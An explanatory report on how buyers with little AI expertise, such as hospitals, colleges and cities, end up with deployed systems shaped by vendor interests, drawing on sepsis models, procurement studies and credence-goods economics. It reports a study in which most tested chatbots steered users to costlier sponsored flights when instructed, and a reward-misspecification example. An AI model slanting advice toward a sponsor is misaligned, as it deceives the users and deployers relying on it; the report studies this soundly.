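# How Low In-House Expertise Shifts Deployed AI Behavior Toward Vendor Interests

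## Who sets the objectives of a purchased AI system

Most organizations that use artificial intelligence (AI) buy it. Hospitals buy software that warns of disease, colleges buy scores that identify students likely to drop out, and cities buy chatbots and transcription tools. Before these products reach a customer, someone has decided what they should predict, which data they should learn from and how readily they should raise an alarm. A buyer needs skilled staff to check those decisions against its own purposes, and without them it has to take the seller's word. A common worry is that AI used by such buyers ends up serving the seller. That worry may be wrong, or right only in some markets, since a seller that depends on renewals has reasons to please its customers. A system can also fail its buyer without benefiting anyone.

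### The parties

The vendor is the company that builds or sells an AI system and keeps control of its design. The deployer is the organization that buys and uses the system. Procurement is the deployer's process of choosing, contracting for and overseeing the system. The deployer's staff act on the outputs, often without having had a say in the purchase. The people affected are the patients, students or residents whom the system scores or answers. Alignment here means how far the system's behavior serves the objectives of the deployer and of the people affected, who do not always want the same thing.

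*Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) draws on fieldwork at a public college in Ontario to describe how vendors and colleges divide control over early warning systems in higher education. The vendor selects the input variables, defines the outcome, assembles the training data and sets the target that the model optimizes. The college receives probability scores and can move the cut-off above which a student counts as at risk, but contracts generally bar it from accessing the model itself. The college is still responsible for whether the results are fair. Its advisors work through lists they had no part in shaping, and those lists omit struggling students whom the model overlooks.

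A deployer's influence over the objectives of a purchased AI system depends on its in-house expertise, meaning its ability to specify, test, monitor and replace the system. Many deployers have little. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* and found that five of the cities had no capacity to develop AI themselves. The sample leaned toward large cities, so the typical American town probably has even less expertise.

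### Where objectives enter a system

The choice with the widest consequences is what the model predicts. Deployers care about things that nobody records directly, such as illness, future job performance or the need for help. Developers therefore train models on a proxy label, a measurable outcome that stands in for the one of interest. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and Coston, 2023) points out that developers tend to use whatever label existing datasets contain. Cost is a large part of the reason. *Predicting with Proxies* (2018) gives the example of diagnosis codes in medical records, which exist only for patients who came in for care. Surveying patients would measure outcomes more accurately, but surveys are expensive and reach only small groups.

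In a ready-made product, the vendor chooses the label, which is the outcome the system is trained to predict. In other cases the deployer chooses it and may choose no better, so a convenient label is not in itself a sign of the vendor's influence. The Ontario college supplied its own definition of an unsuccessful student, which grouped those who failed with those who ran out of money or transferred to another institution. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions wanted to find welfare fraud, but its label covered any claim containing an inaccuracy, including honest mistakes, according to Coston (2026) in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*.

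Training data also shape a system's objectives, but less visibly. A model trained on years when most international students graduated will give a struggling international student a reassuring score. The vendor usually supplies the data, although some products let the deployer retrain the model. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) retrained a model at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. The model came from Epic, a large maker of hospital record software, and predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic fixed the model's architecture, inputs and training settings. The hospital group matched the inputs to its own records and trained the model on about 250,000 of its patient encounters, which takes a data team that many hospitals lack.

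A threshold determines which risk scores trigger an alert. The deployer often makes the final choice. For example, Epic recommends a starting threshold for its sepsis model, and each health system sets its own. But if the deployer never changes the default settings, the vendor's choices become the deployer's policy. *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users* reports that many hospitals, lacking evidence on how many irrelevant alerts prescribers will tolerate, have simply switched on the main medication alerts that their record system offers.

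Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, also take objectives from written instructions. The company that builds a product on such a model writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that precedes every conversation and that users normally never see. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes one company's approach to ranking instructions. Developers and users cannot override OpenAI's hard rules, but they can override a larger set of defaults. When instructions conflict, OpenAI's come first, then those of the developer who built the product, then the user's. A city that buys a finished chatbot may therefore rank below both the model's maker and the vendor, but it ranks one place higher if it writes its own system prompt.

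Pricing changes what a vendor has reason to supply. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models a chatbot platform that earns money from subscriptions and advertising and designs its quality levels accordingly. A cap on advertising reduces the damage that ads do to answers, but it also cuts revenue that helps pay for quality, so users do not necessarily gain. The vendor decides which options the deployer can choose from. Free tools can also carry risks. One city official told Johnson and colleagues about an employee's use of a free transcription tool, which could have exposed residents' information and given the vendor data for improving its models.

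Objectives can change again after the sale. The vendor decides when to release a new version and on what terms, and the deployer decides whether to adopt it. Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. By the company's count, 125 health care organizations were running the first version in May 2025 and 78 were running the second. McConvey and colleagues note that vendors often give colleges risk scores once, at enrollment, and that updated scores during the term require an additional license or manual work.

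### Measuring a system, and choosing its threshold

Suppose a hospital runs a warning tool on 1,000 patients, 30 of whom have the disease. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the tool flags. At 60% sensitivity, it flags 18 of the 30 and misses 12. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the tool does not flag. At 90% specificity, it does not flag 873 of the other 970 and wrongly flags 97. Staff therefore receive 115 alerts, of which 18, or about 16%, are correct. This percentage is the positive predictive value (PPV).

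The AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, describes the scores before anyone picks a threshold. Pairing each of the 30 patients who have the disease with each of the 970 who do not makes 29,100 pairs. The AUROC is the share of pairs in which the patient with the disease has the higher score, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

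A tool with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms, because the PPV depends on how common the disease is and the AUROC does not. If 90 of the 1,000 patients had the disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would yield 54 true alerts and 91 false ones, a PPV of 37%. A vendor's PPV from a sicker population will therefore overstate the tool's PPV in a healthier one. These figures are invented but close to real ones. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested Epic's second version in three hospitals where 3.3% of hospitalizations involved sepsis. Counting each hospitalization once, it found a sensitivity of 62%, a specificity of 87.6% and a high AUROC of 0.86, but a PPV of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one.

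Lowering the threshold catches more cases but also produces more false alarms. The middle row below shows the example above, and the other two rows show plausible settings for the same tool.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases caught | Cases missed | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40% | 96% | 12 | 18 | 39 | 24% |
| Middle | 60% | 90% | 18 | 12 | 97 | 16% |
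| Low | 80% | 80% | 24 | 6 | 194 | 11% |

The low setting resembles one that Dutta and colleagues measured, with a sensitivity of 82.4% and a PPV of 11.4%.

Which row is best depends on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. Moving from the high setting to the middle one catches six more patients but adds 58 false alarms, about ten for each patient. Moving from middle to low catches another six but adds 97 false alarms, about 16 for each patient. A hospital that considers one missed case as bad as 12 false alarms should choose the middle setting, while one that considers it as bad as 20 should choose the low setting. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* argues that the threshold should reflect the available beds and staff as well as the model's accuracy.

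A vendor does not staff the ward, so false alarms affect it little, while a missing warning might lead to a lawsuit. *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability* (Ridgely and Greenberg, 2012) described this problem in software that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. Vendors' lawyers advised that a missing interaction could become the focus of a claim, so vendors shipped hugely over-inclusive lists of warnings and wrote contracts that stopped hospitals from changing the severity levels. Clinicians override up to 90% of such alerts, according to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, and miss important warnings among them. Ridgely and Greenberg found practically no case law on the subject, so vendors were responding more to fear of liability than to past cases. The pattern is not universal, since Epic's sepsis model has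 an adjustable threshold.

### Three reasons a system may fail its deployer

A purchased system may perform poorly because someone designed it to benefit the vendor or a sponsor. The vendor may also have chosen what was convenient, such as a training label that was cheap to collect or one setting for all customers. Or the system may just be inaccurate. All three problems can look the same to the deployer, who sees the wrong patients getting attention or a chatbot giving poor advice. They need different remedies, and only the first two shift the system's behavior toward the vendor's interests.

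Evidence of deliberate favoring has to show that a system's recommendations depend on who pays. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed this for a simulated flight-booking assistant. The system prompt encouraged the model to favor certain airlines that paid the company a commission. The researchers drew those airlines at random for each trial, so a preference for the sponsored airlines could not come from the merits of a particular airline. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, although it cost nearly twice as much. The experiment shows that a short instruction can redirect a system, but not that any given vendor has written one. For a product already on sale, the equivalent evidence would be the system prompt, a sponsorship contract, internal documents, or a test that swaps the vendor's product for a rival's and holds everything else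 fixed.

When a vendor chooses a label for convenience, the system does well on that label but badly on the outcome the deployer wanted, and its errors follow from the difference between the two. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues) found this in a commercial tool that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The tool was meant to find people with complex health needs, but it predicted health care costs, and because of unequal access to care, the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. At the score that triggered automatic enrollment, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The patients in the study were under risk-based contracts, which tie a health system's income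 to the cost of care, so predicting costs may have suited the deployer even though it failed the patients.

Coston offers a statistical test for this kind of failure. The evaluator names one or more acceptable outcomes and one that the model should not be predicting, such as race or a different illness. The evaluator then recalibrates the model's scores for each outcome, so that differences in how common the outcomes are do not distort the result, and compares the model's average prediction error, or loss, on each. The model passes only if its loss on the forbidden outcome is reliably higher than its loss on every acceptable one. In Coston's admissions example, the model passed for gender but not for race. A failed test is inconclusive because a valid model can also fail, and a pass does not show that the model is accurate.

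Plain inaccuracy shows up as poor results even on the vendor's own label, with errors that favor nobody. Some failures can fit more than one category. An over-inclusive list of drug warnings is convenient for the vendor and also protects it from lawsuits, and a vendor may leave an honest error in place because no customer has had the expertise to notice it. Showing that low expertise causes any of these failures, rather than merely accompanying them, would require comparing what expert and inexpert deployers get from the same vendor, or what one deployer gets before and after it learns to test the system.

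### What a deployer needs in order to check a system

Local validation, which means checking a system on the deployer's own cases, first requires a lot of data. If the system's measured sensitivity is 60% on the example's 30 true cases, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from a little over 40% to about 75%. With 1,000 true cases, the margin shrinks to about three percentage points either way, but finding that many at 3% prevalence requires more than 30,000 patients. Tuttle and colleagues gathered 1,049 sepsis cases from three hospitals in eleven weeks, but a small rural hospital might need years to gather that many.

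The deployer also needs its own labels, because the vendor's label may itself be in question. When Dutta and colleagues scored one model on the same 198,494 encounters against three standard definitions of sepsis, the AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition. Someone has to choose the definition, write the database queries that apply it and check the queries against a sample of patient records. That takes clinicians, data engineers and a statistician, or at least people who can do parts of each job.

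A deployer needs more access to find the cause of a failure than to measure performance. To measure performance, it needs the score and time of each prediction, ideally from a silent trial in which the system runs on live cases but staff do not see its output, as in both sepsis studies. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the disparity to the cost label because they had the tool's inputs, outputs and objective function, along with data on the patients' later health. They argue that without the training data and the objective, researchers can only guess at the mechanism.

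Finally, the deployer needs to secure a contractual right to test the system, and to do so early. The cities that Johnson and colleagues studied had to sign contracts before they could use systems behind vendors' paywalls, and several officials regretted their terms after harms surfaced. Some cities now draw on a template from the GovAI Coalition, a group of local governments, that requires the vendor to provide a way to monitor and audit performance. Such clauses often do not cover free and low-cost tools, because employees can acquire them without negotiation, and the city then accepts the vendor's terms of use unchanged.

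## What economic theory predicts when buyers cannot judge quality

Economic models of sellers who know more than their buyers predate commercial AI, and they predict different outcomes. In some, good products vanish from the market. In others, the seller neglects whatever the buyer cannot see, and in a few, the buyer does as well as an expert would. The outcome depends on what the buyer can observe, what it can prove in court and how easily it can leave.

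### Hidden quality

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to show how hidden quality can destroy a market. Owners know how good their cars are, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale, so all cars sell at one price. In Akerlof's example, quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that. At a price of 1, only owners of cars below quality 1 will sell. Those cars average 0.5 and are worth 0.75 to a buyer, who therefore refuses to pay 1. Every other price fails in the same way, because the average quality on offer is half the price or less. Nobody trades, although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

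A vendor that tests its product carefully at many hospitals similarly needs a higher price to cover the testing, but deployers who cannot recognize the better product will not pay it. Akerlof counted this lost trade among the costs of dishonesty, on top of what cheated buyers lose. But a used car's quality is already set when it goes on sale, so his used-car example is better at explaining which products reach the market than how vendors design them.

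Good sellers can escape the problem if they can prove their quality. David Autor, an economist at MIT, made this point in a 2004 lecture quoted in Athenarium's *Cars and lemons*. When the best sellers publish credible results, buyers assume the worst about sellers who publish nothing, so the next-best sellers have reason to publish too. According to Autor, whether this happens or Akerlof's outcome does depends on whether sellers can credibly disclose their quality and what disclosure costs. An inexpert deployer may be unable to tell whether a vendor's results are credible or merely flattering.

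Car buyers can learn a car's quality by driving it, but buyers of some goods never learn the quality of what they bought. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter give clothes as an example of search goods, which buyers can judge by inspection, and wine as an example of experience goods, which they can judge after drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, which buyers cannot judge even after use, with repair work as the typical case. A hospital's warning tool has features of all three. Staff can inspect its screens before the purchase and learn how fast it runs by using it, but they may never find out how many more patients a better tool would have caught. A hospital that can run its own validation does find out, so the same product can be a credence good for one deployer but not for another.

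### When sellers of credence goods are honest

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) combines most of the earlier models into one. A customer has either a minor or a major problem and does not know which. An expert diagnoses it and supplies either a cheap treatment, which cures only the minor problem, or an expensive one, which cures both. The expert can cheat by supplying too little, supplying too much, or charging for more than they supplied. With AI, the cheap treatment might be a standard installation and the expensive one a version adapted to the deployer's patients.

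Their main result is that the market delivers honest service if customers are alike, each customer stays with the expert who made the diagnosis, and the customer is protected by at least one of verifiability and liability. Verifiability means that the customer can prove which treatment it received, and liability means that the expert cannot get away with a treatment that is too weak.

The right prices remove a vendor's incentive to mislead buyers. Suppose a standard installation costs the vendor 20, an adapted one costs 60, and buyers can verify which one they got. At prices of 30 and 90, the vendor earns 10 on the standard version and 30 on the adapted one, so it gains by recommending adaptation to everyone. At 30 and 70, it earns 10 either way and has no reason to give bad advice. Buyers who know the vendor's costs can work out its margins from the price list, and they will prefer vendors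 with equal margins. If buyers cannot verify which version they got but can hold the vendor liable for one that doesn't meet their needs, a single price for both versions removes the incentive to overcharge.

With neither protection, the expert always supplies the cheap treatment, whatever the customer needs. Competition lowers the price to the cost of the cheap treatment, but experts still don't supply the expensive one because customers couldn't tell that they had received it. If 70% of hospitals need only the standard version, buying may still be worthwhile, and the market survives with the other 30% badly served. If too few do, hospitals don't buy and the market collapses.

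Deployers of AI may find it harder to judge quality than the customers in this model, who notice when a treatment fails. Every warning tool misses some patients, so a hospital can't tell from a missed case that it bought the wrong version. Dulleck and Kerschbamer acknowledge the same difficulty in medicine, where good treatments sometimes fail. They also doubt that equal margins are realistic, since few drivers would accept the same markup on a fuse as on an engine. Equal margins would be even harder for software vendors, because an extra copy of a standard product costs almost nothing to make, so nearly its whole price is margin.

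### Paying for what the buyer can measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied a worker who does several kinds of work for one client. The client pays a fixed fee plus a bonus that rises with measured performance. The worker puts more effort into each task until the extra pay no longer justifies the extra effort. If the worker's fatigue depends only on total effort, any bonus for the measured task draws all effort away from the unmeasured one.

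Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when a job is worthless without a task the client cannot measure, the best contract pays a fixed fee and no bonus, even if the client can measure the job's other task well. The proof assumes that people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the client asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why contracts for home remodeling rarely reward finishing on time, while contracts for commercial buildings often do. Commercial construction is more standardized, and commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality, so they can reward speed without losing quality, which homeowners cannot do. By the same reasoning, a hospital that chooses tools by their advertised accuracy, and cannot check anything else, may be paying its vendor to neglect the rest.

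Restrictions can partly substitute for incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should limit employees' outside business most strictly when it cannot measure performance in their main job well. By this logic, a deployer that cannot tell whether a chatbot's advice is slanted could forbid the vendor from taking commissions.

### Gaps in the contract

Even a deployer that recognizes quality may be unable to enforce it. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, asked when a government should run a service such as a prison itself and when it should hire a contractor. The provider can look for ways to cut costs, which usually lower quality, and for ways to improve quality. Nobody can describe these changes in advance, so the contract leaves them out and whoever controls the facility decides whether to make them.

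A private contractor can cut costs without the government's approval, and it keeps the whole saving while bearing none of the loss in quality. Suppose a cost cut takes 5 in effort, saves 10 and makes the service worth 8 less. The contractor gains 5, but the two parties together lose 3. To be paid for an improvement, the contractor has to negotiate with the government, and in the model they split its value equally. If an improvement is worth 10 and takes 6 in effort, the two would gain 4 together, but the contractor does not make it because it would receive only 5. A government employee has even weaker incentives to cut costs or improve quality, because every change needs the government's approval and the government can replace the employee. So private provision is generally cheaper, but its quality may be higher or lower.

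Hart and colleagues assume that both parties can see quality but neither can prove it to a court. It is therefore not enough for the buyer's staff to recognize a bad system. They also have to either write what they know into the contract, for example as an acceptance test the system must pass before the buyer pays, or be ready to switch vendors.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares training AI to writing an incomplete contract. An engineer who writes a reward function, the formula that scores a system's behavior during training, cannot foresee every situation. Covering more situations takes more work, and engineers do not know how to express some goals at all. In one example, a robot that earns points for carrying boxes across a room knocks over a vase in its path because the reward function doesn't mention vases. A human mover whose contract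 doesn't mention vases either would walk around it, knowing that breaking it would violate ordinary decency and that courts and employers would hold it against them. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the comparison to language models, where a complete contract would need to specify the right reward for every possible pair of input and output.

A deployer that buys AI depends on its contract with the vendor and on the objective the vendor used to train the model, and both are incomplete. The vendor can use gaps in the contract to save money, but gaps in the training objective may produce behavior that benefits no one, including the vendor.

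A vendor's position strengthens after the sale. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) surveys the economics of customers who cannot easily switch vendors. If switching would cost a deployer $100, its current vendor can charge up to $100 more than a rival for the same service. Vendors anticipate this and compete for new customers with introductory offers and price wars. This can adequately replace ordinary competition, and early discounts may make up for what the deployer later overpays. But vendors compensate the deployer only in ways it can see, so a vendor courting a deployer with little expertise has more reason to offer a low first-year price than better testing.

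### A worked model

A small model separates neglect from favoring. Its numbers are illustrative. Let k stand for the buyer's expertise, from 0 for a buyer who can judge only what is on the surface to 1 for one who can judge everything. The vendor chooses visible effort e1, such as a polished demonstration, and hidden effort e2, such as testing on patients like the buyer's own. It earns 1 for each unit of visible effort and k for each unit of hidden effort, and each kind of effort costs it half its square. The vendor's payoff is

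e1 + k·e2 − ½e1² − ½e2².

The vendor adds each kind of effort until another unit costs as much as it earns. Another unit of visible effort costs e1 and earns 1, so the vendor chooses e1 = 1. Another unit of hidden effort costs e2 and earns k, so it chooses e2 = k. If the buyer values visible effort at 1 per unit and hidden effort at 3, it receives a total value of 1 + 3k.

The vendor can also add an amount e3 of a feature that serves itself, such as a tilt toward its own products. Each unit brings the vendor a private gain of 1 and an expected penalty of 2k, since expert buyers are more likely to catch it. Building the feature costs e3²/2. The vendor therefore chooses e3 = 1 − 2k, or zero once k reaches 1/2.

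| Expertise k | Visible effort e1 | Hidden effort e2 | Value of e1 and e2 to the buyer | Vendor-serving feature e3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The part of the model with e1 and e2 predicts neglect. When the buyer lacks expertise, the vendor skips work that earns it nothing, but it does not act against the buyer. The e3 part predicts favoring, but only because the model lets the vendor gain from tilting the product. If the vendor could not gain this way, e3 would be zero at every level of buyer expertise.

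Favoring disappears at k = 0.5, while neglect continues to shrink until k = 1. Raising the penalty from 2k to 4k would end favoring sooner, at k = 0.25, but would not change hidden effort, because the penalty does not apply to it. Even full expertise does not eliminate neglect. The hidden effort that maximizes the buyer's value minus the vendor's cost is 3, but a vendor with a fully expert buyer stops at 1 because it earns only a third of what the work is worth.

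The improvement in the table is smooth because the two kinds of effort have separate costs. If the vendor instead has one team, whose cost is half the square of total effort, it assigns everyone to the better-paid task. For any k below 1, that is the visible task, and the buyer's value stays at 1. Following Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for weaker incentives, a buyer with k = 0.5 could do better by cutting the reward for visible effort to 0.5, so that the vendor earns the same from either task. Total effort falls to 0.5, but if the vendor agrees to spend it all on hidden work, the buyer receives 1.5.

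### Why a vendor might serve inexpert buyers well

Some work improves both the visible and the hidden parts of a product. Cleaner training data, for example, can make a demonstration more impressive and the live system more accurate. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that rewarding the measured task is then more worthwhile, because it also makes the unmeasured task easier. Subtracting half the product of e1 and e2 from the vendor's costs adds this effect to the model. When the buyer has no expertise (k = 0), visible effort then rises to 4/3 and hidden effort to 2/3, and the buyer receives about 3.3 instead of 1, nearly as much as the fully expert buyer in the table.

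A buyer can also benefit from the expertise of a vendor's other customers. Suppose a vendor sells the same product to equally large customers, a quarter of whom have k = 1 while the rest have k = 0. The average reward for hidden effort is 0.25, so every customer receives 1.75. The inexpert customers gain 0.75 because the experts also buy the product, but the experts lose 2.25 of the 4 they would have received from a product made for them.

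That protection fails when the vendor can treat customers differently. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that a seller with market power may give careful advice to its most profitable customers and sell the others a treatment without a real diagnosis. In *Too Much or Too Little?* (2023), Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Konovalov also find that sellers discriminate through the amount of advice they offer. When customers differ mainly in how much it costs to serve them properly, some receive more than they need. An AI vendor may sell everyone the same model but vary how much it helps them with thresholds and local testing.

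Reputation could protect buyers who cannot judge quality. Akerlof noted that a brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by buying less in future. He argued that restaurant chains in the United States cluster along highways between cities because few diners there know the local alternatives. But reputation reflects only what someone has learned about quality, and buyers of a credence good may learn nothing. A public test would give them information about quality. If it let every buyer judge a product as well as a buyer with k = 0.6 can, differences in expertise below 0.6 would stop mattering. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite models in which sellers' concern for their reputation makes the problem worse.

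Competition helps buyers most on the qualities they can compare. A textbook chapter, *Asymmetric Information*, gives the example of an insect repellent that is too weak to repel anything but that buyers believe works. Competition drives the price down until no producer makes a profit, yet buyers still waste their money. So poor results alone do not show that a vendor has profited from the deployer's ignorance.

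Liability gives the vendor a reason to prevent hidden failures, but only those that a court can recognize. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, liability stops sellers from providing treatment that is too weak, but they are still tempted to supply or charge for too much. The overlong lists of drug warnings that Ridgely and Greenberg described fit this pattern. A longer liability period also weakens the customer's incentive to take care, and a vendor could reasonably object to paying for errors caused by the deployer's bad data.

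The strongest argument for buying is that the vendor knows more. If a deployer with little expertise could build only a system worth 0.5, a neglected product worth 1 is still twice as good. But if each unit of deliberate favoring (e3) reduces the product's value to the buyer by 1, the product is worth nothing to a buyer with no expertise, and building is better. The incentives that Hart and colleagues describe also support buying when quality matters more than cost cutting, because a contractor gains more from an improvement than an employee does.

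A deployer's ignorance can encourage the vendor to learn. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw this point from a 1997 model by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole. An agent has less reason to study a problem if it expects a well-informed principal to overrule it. A principal who stays uninformed in effect commits not to interfere. But the deployer benefits only if the vendor uses what it learns on the deployer's behalf.

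### Predictions that evidence can check

Most of these arguments imply that a deployer with little expertise gets less than it could, but they differ on where the shortfall appears and who benefits from it.

| Argument | What should be true if it holds | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden quality drives out good products | Careful vendors cannot charge more until a trusted outside test exists | Prices follow quality even without such a test |
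| The vendor neglects hidden work | Inexpert deployers get the same visible features as experts but worse results on outcomes they do not measure | The same vendor's expert and inexpert customers get equal results |
| The vendor favors itself | Recommendations change with who pays, most of all where nobody checks | Recommendations stay the same when the payment changes |
| Contracts leave gaps | Quality slips on points the contract omits, even for expert deployers | Quality holds up on those points |
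| Switching is costly | Terms are generous before the sale and worse later, mainly where leaving is expensive | Captive and mobile customers get similar terms over time |
| Other customers supply the expertise | Parts that all customers share are equally good for everyone, while tailored parts vary with expertise | Shared parts stay poor despite many expert customers |
| The vendor knows more | Inexpert deployers do better with a purchased system than with their own | Simple systems built in-house perform as well |

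Expert deployers also tend to be large and well funded, with cleaner data, and any of these could improve a system's results. Comparing big hospitals with small ones would therefore exaggerate the effect of expertise. Better evidence would come from changing what buyers can check while everything else stays the same, for example through a new public test or a randomly assigned audit. The neglect argument gains support if vendors respond by improving only what the test or audit measures. If a tilt toward sponsors also disappears, that supports the argument that vendors favor themselves.

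Testing the vendor-skill argument requires comparing the purchased system with what the deployer would have used instead, whether a simpler tool, a system built by its own staff or no AI at all. Comparing it with what an expert would have obtained is not enough, because a system can fall well short of that and still be the deployer's best available option.

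## Experiments and natural experiments on expert and inexpert buyers

Expert buyers also tend to be larger and richer, so the most informative studies are those in which researchers control what a buyer knows or seems to know. Economists have done this with students in a laboratory, taxi passengers and owners of broken laptops. They can't randomly assign competence in government purchasing, so there they have looked for chance events that change it. All these studies concern ordinary goods and services, and most measure prices, delays and cost overruns, so applying their findings to AI requires a separate argument.

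### A laboratory market

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's theory, either verifiability or liability is enough to keep sellers honest. Dulleck and colleagues tested this with 936 students who played buyers and sellers for 16 rounds. In each round, a buyer had an even chance of needing a low-quality or a high-quality good and did not know which. Supplying the low quality cost the seller 2 points, and the high quality cost 6. A sufficient good was worth 10 points to the buyer, and an insufficient one nothing. Sellers posted a price for each quality, and buyers chose whether to trade. If a buyer refused, both sides received 1.6 points. Otherwise, the seller learned what the buyer needed, then decided what to supply and which price to charge.

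The researchers switched four conditions on or off, creating 16 versions of the market. Liability stopped sellers from supplying too little, and verifiability stopped them from charging for a quality they had not supplied. Reputation let buyers recognize sellers they had met before, and competition let them choose among four sellers. The table shows selected results. "Undersupplied" is the share of buyers needing high quality who received low quality. "Overcharged" is the share of buyers needing and receiving low quality who paid the high-quality price.

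| Conditions in force | Buyers who traded | Possible gains from trade achieved | Undersupplied | Overcharged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 18% | 53% | 88% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% | ruled out |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | ruled out | 75% |
| Reputation | 63% | 27% | 56% | 62% |
| Competition | 73% | 13% | 73% | 79% |
| Competition and reputation | 85% | 14% | 64% | 62% |
| Competition, reputation and verifiability | 93% | 46% | 36% | ruled out |

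Liability worked as the theory predicts, but verifiability alone had no benefit because sellers rarely chose prices that gave them equal margins on both qualities. Equal margins required prices 4 points apart, matching the difference in costs, and only about 4% of sellers' offers met this condition. The most common prices under verifiability were 6 for the low quality and 8 for the high quality. These prices look fair because an honest seller and the buyer would each earn 3 points on average. But the seller earns 4 points on the low quality and only 2 on the high quality, and so gains by undersupplying.

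Verifiability helped buyers more when they could also compare sellers (competition) and remember them (reputation). The market achieved 46% of the possible gains with verifiability, competition and reputation, compared with 96% with liability, competition and reputation.

Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but buyers lost much of the benefit to poor quality. When competition was the only condition added, undersupply rose from 53% to 73%, although Dulleck and colleagues found no clear effect of competition on undersupply across the whole experiment. Even in the market with no protections, 27% of sellers supplied the right quality in all 16 rounds.

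Students playing for about 14 euros each may not behave like professionals. *The Economics of Credence Goods – a Survey of Recent Lab and Field Experiments* (Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2017) reports a repeat of the experiment with 96 car mechanics as sellers. As before, liability raised efficiency and verifiability did not. The mechanics were more likely than the students to supply the high quality to buyers who didn't need it, but that difference faded over the rounds.

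A more serious limit is that the experiment's rules enforced liability perfectly. A real vendor can undersupply, and the buyer then has to notice the failure and prove it. The 84% is therefore closer to an upper limit on what a liability clause or an acceptance test could achieve than to a forecast. Buyers were also never told which quality they needed, so the experiment compares ways of protecting inexpert buyers and does not show how much expertise helps.

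### Customers who seem to know

*What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2013) tested how sellers respond to a customer's knowledge by sending undercover passengers on 348 taxi rides in Athens. The passengers traveled in groups of three, leaving the same taxi stand for the same destination a minute or two apart. One named the destination in Greek. Another added, also in Greek, that he did not know the city. The third said the same in English, which suggested that he did not know the fare rules either; a Greek visitor probably would, because they are the same throughout Greece. The passengers rotated among the roles and carried GPS loggers, which recorded the route so that the researchers could calculate the correct fare.

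The drivers cheated each passenger on what that passenger seemed not to know. *Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013) found that passengers who said they did not know the city were taken on detours about twice as long as the locals'. Kerschbamer and Sutter put the detours at roughly 5% of the distance traveled and their cost at less than 1 euro per ride. Drivers overcharged 23% of the English speakers and 6% of the Greek speakers with false bills, typically by about 3 euros.

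Cheating is easy to identify in taxi rides. In a 2011 version of the paper, Balafoutas and colleagues point out that a needless car repair might reflect incompetence or excessive caution, which rarely explain a long detour. The results on overcharging are the most doubtful, because drivers may have been more willing to cheat foreigners because they were foreign, and the experiment cannot separate that motive from the passengers' ignorance of the fares. The results on detours are less doubtful, since both kinds of Greek speaker can be compared. Most drivers were still honest and charged 77% of the English speakers correctly, although the drivers could expect never to see these passengers again.

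Records of ordinary taxi trips show a similar pattern. Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi matched taxi trips with Uber trips that had the same best route. Taxi drivers added about 7% to airport trips, and more when the passenger was not local. Uber drivers were more likely to take detours on airport routes when surge pricing was high, so detours depended on the driver's potential gain as well as the passenger's knowledge. One of the three researchers worked for Uber.

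Some patients are medical experts themselves. A 1993 Swiss study by Domenighetti and colleagues, cited by Balafoutas and colleagues, found that the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. The study is weaker evidence than the taxi experiment because doctors and their families may also be healthier or warier of surgery.

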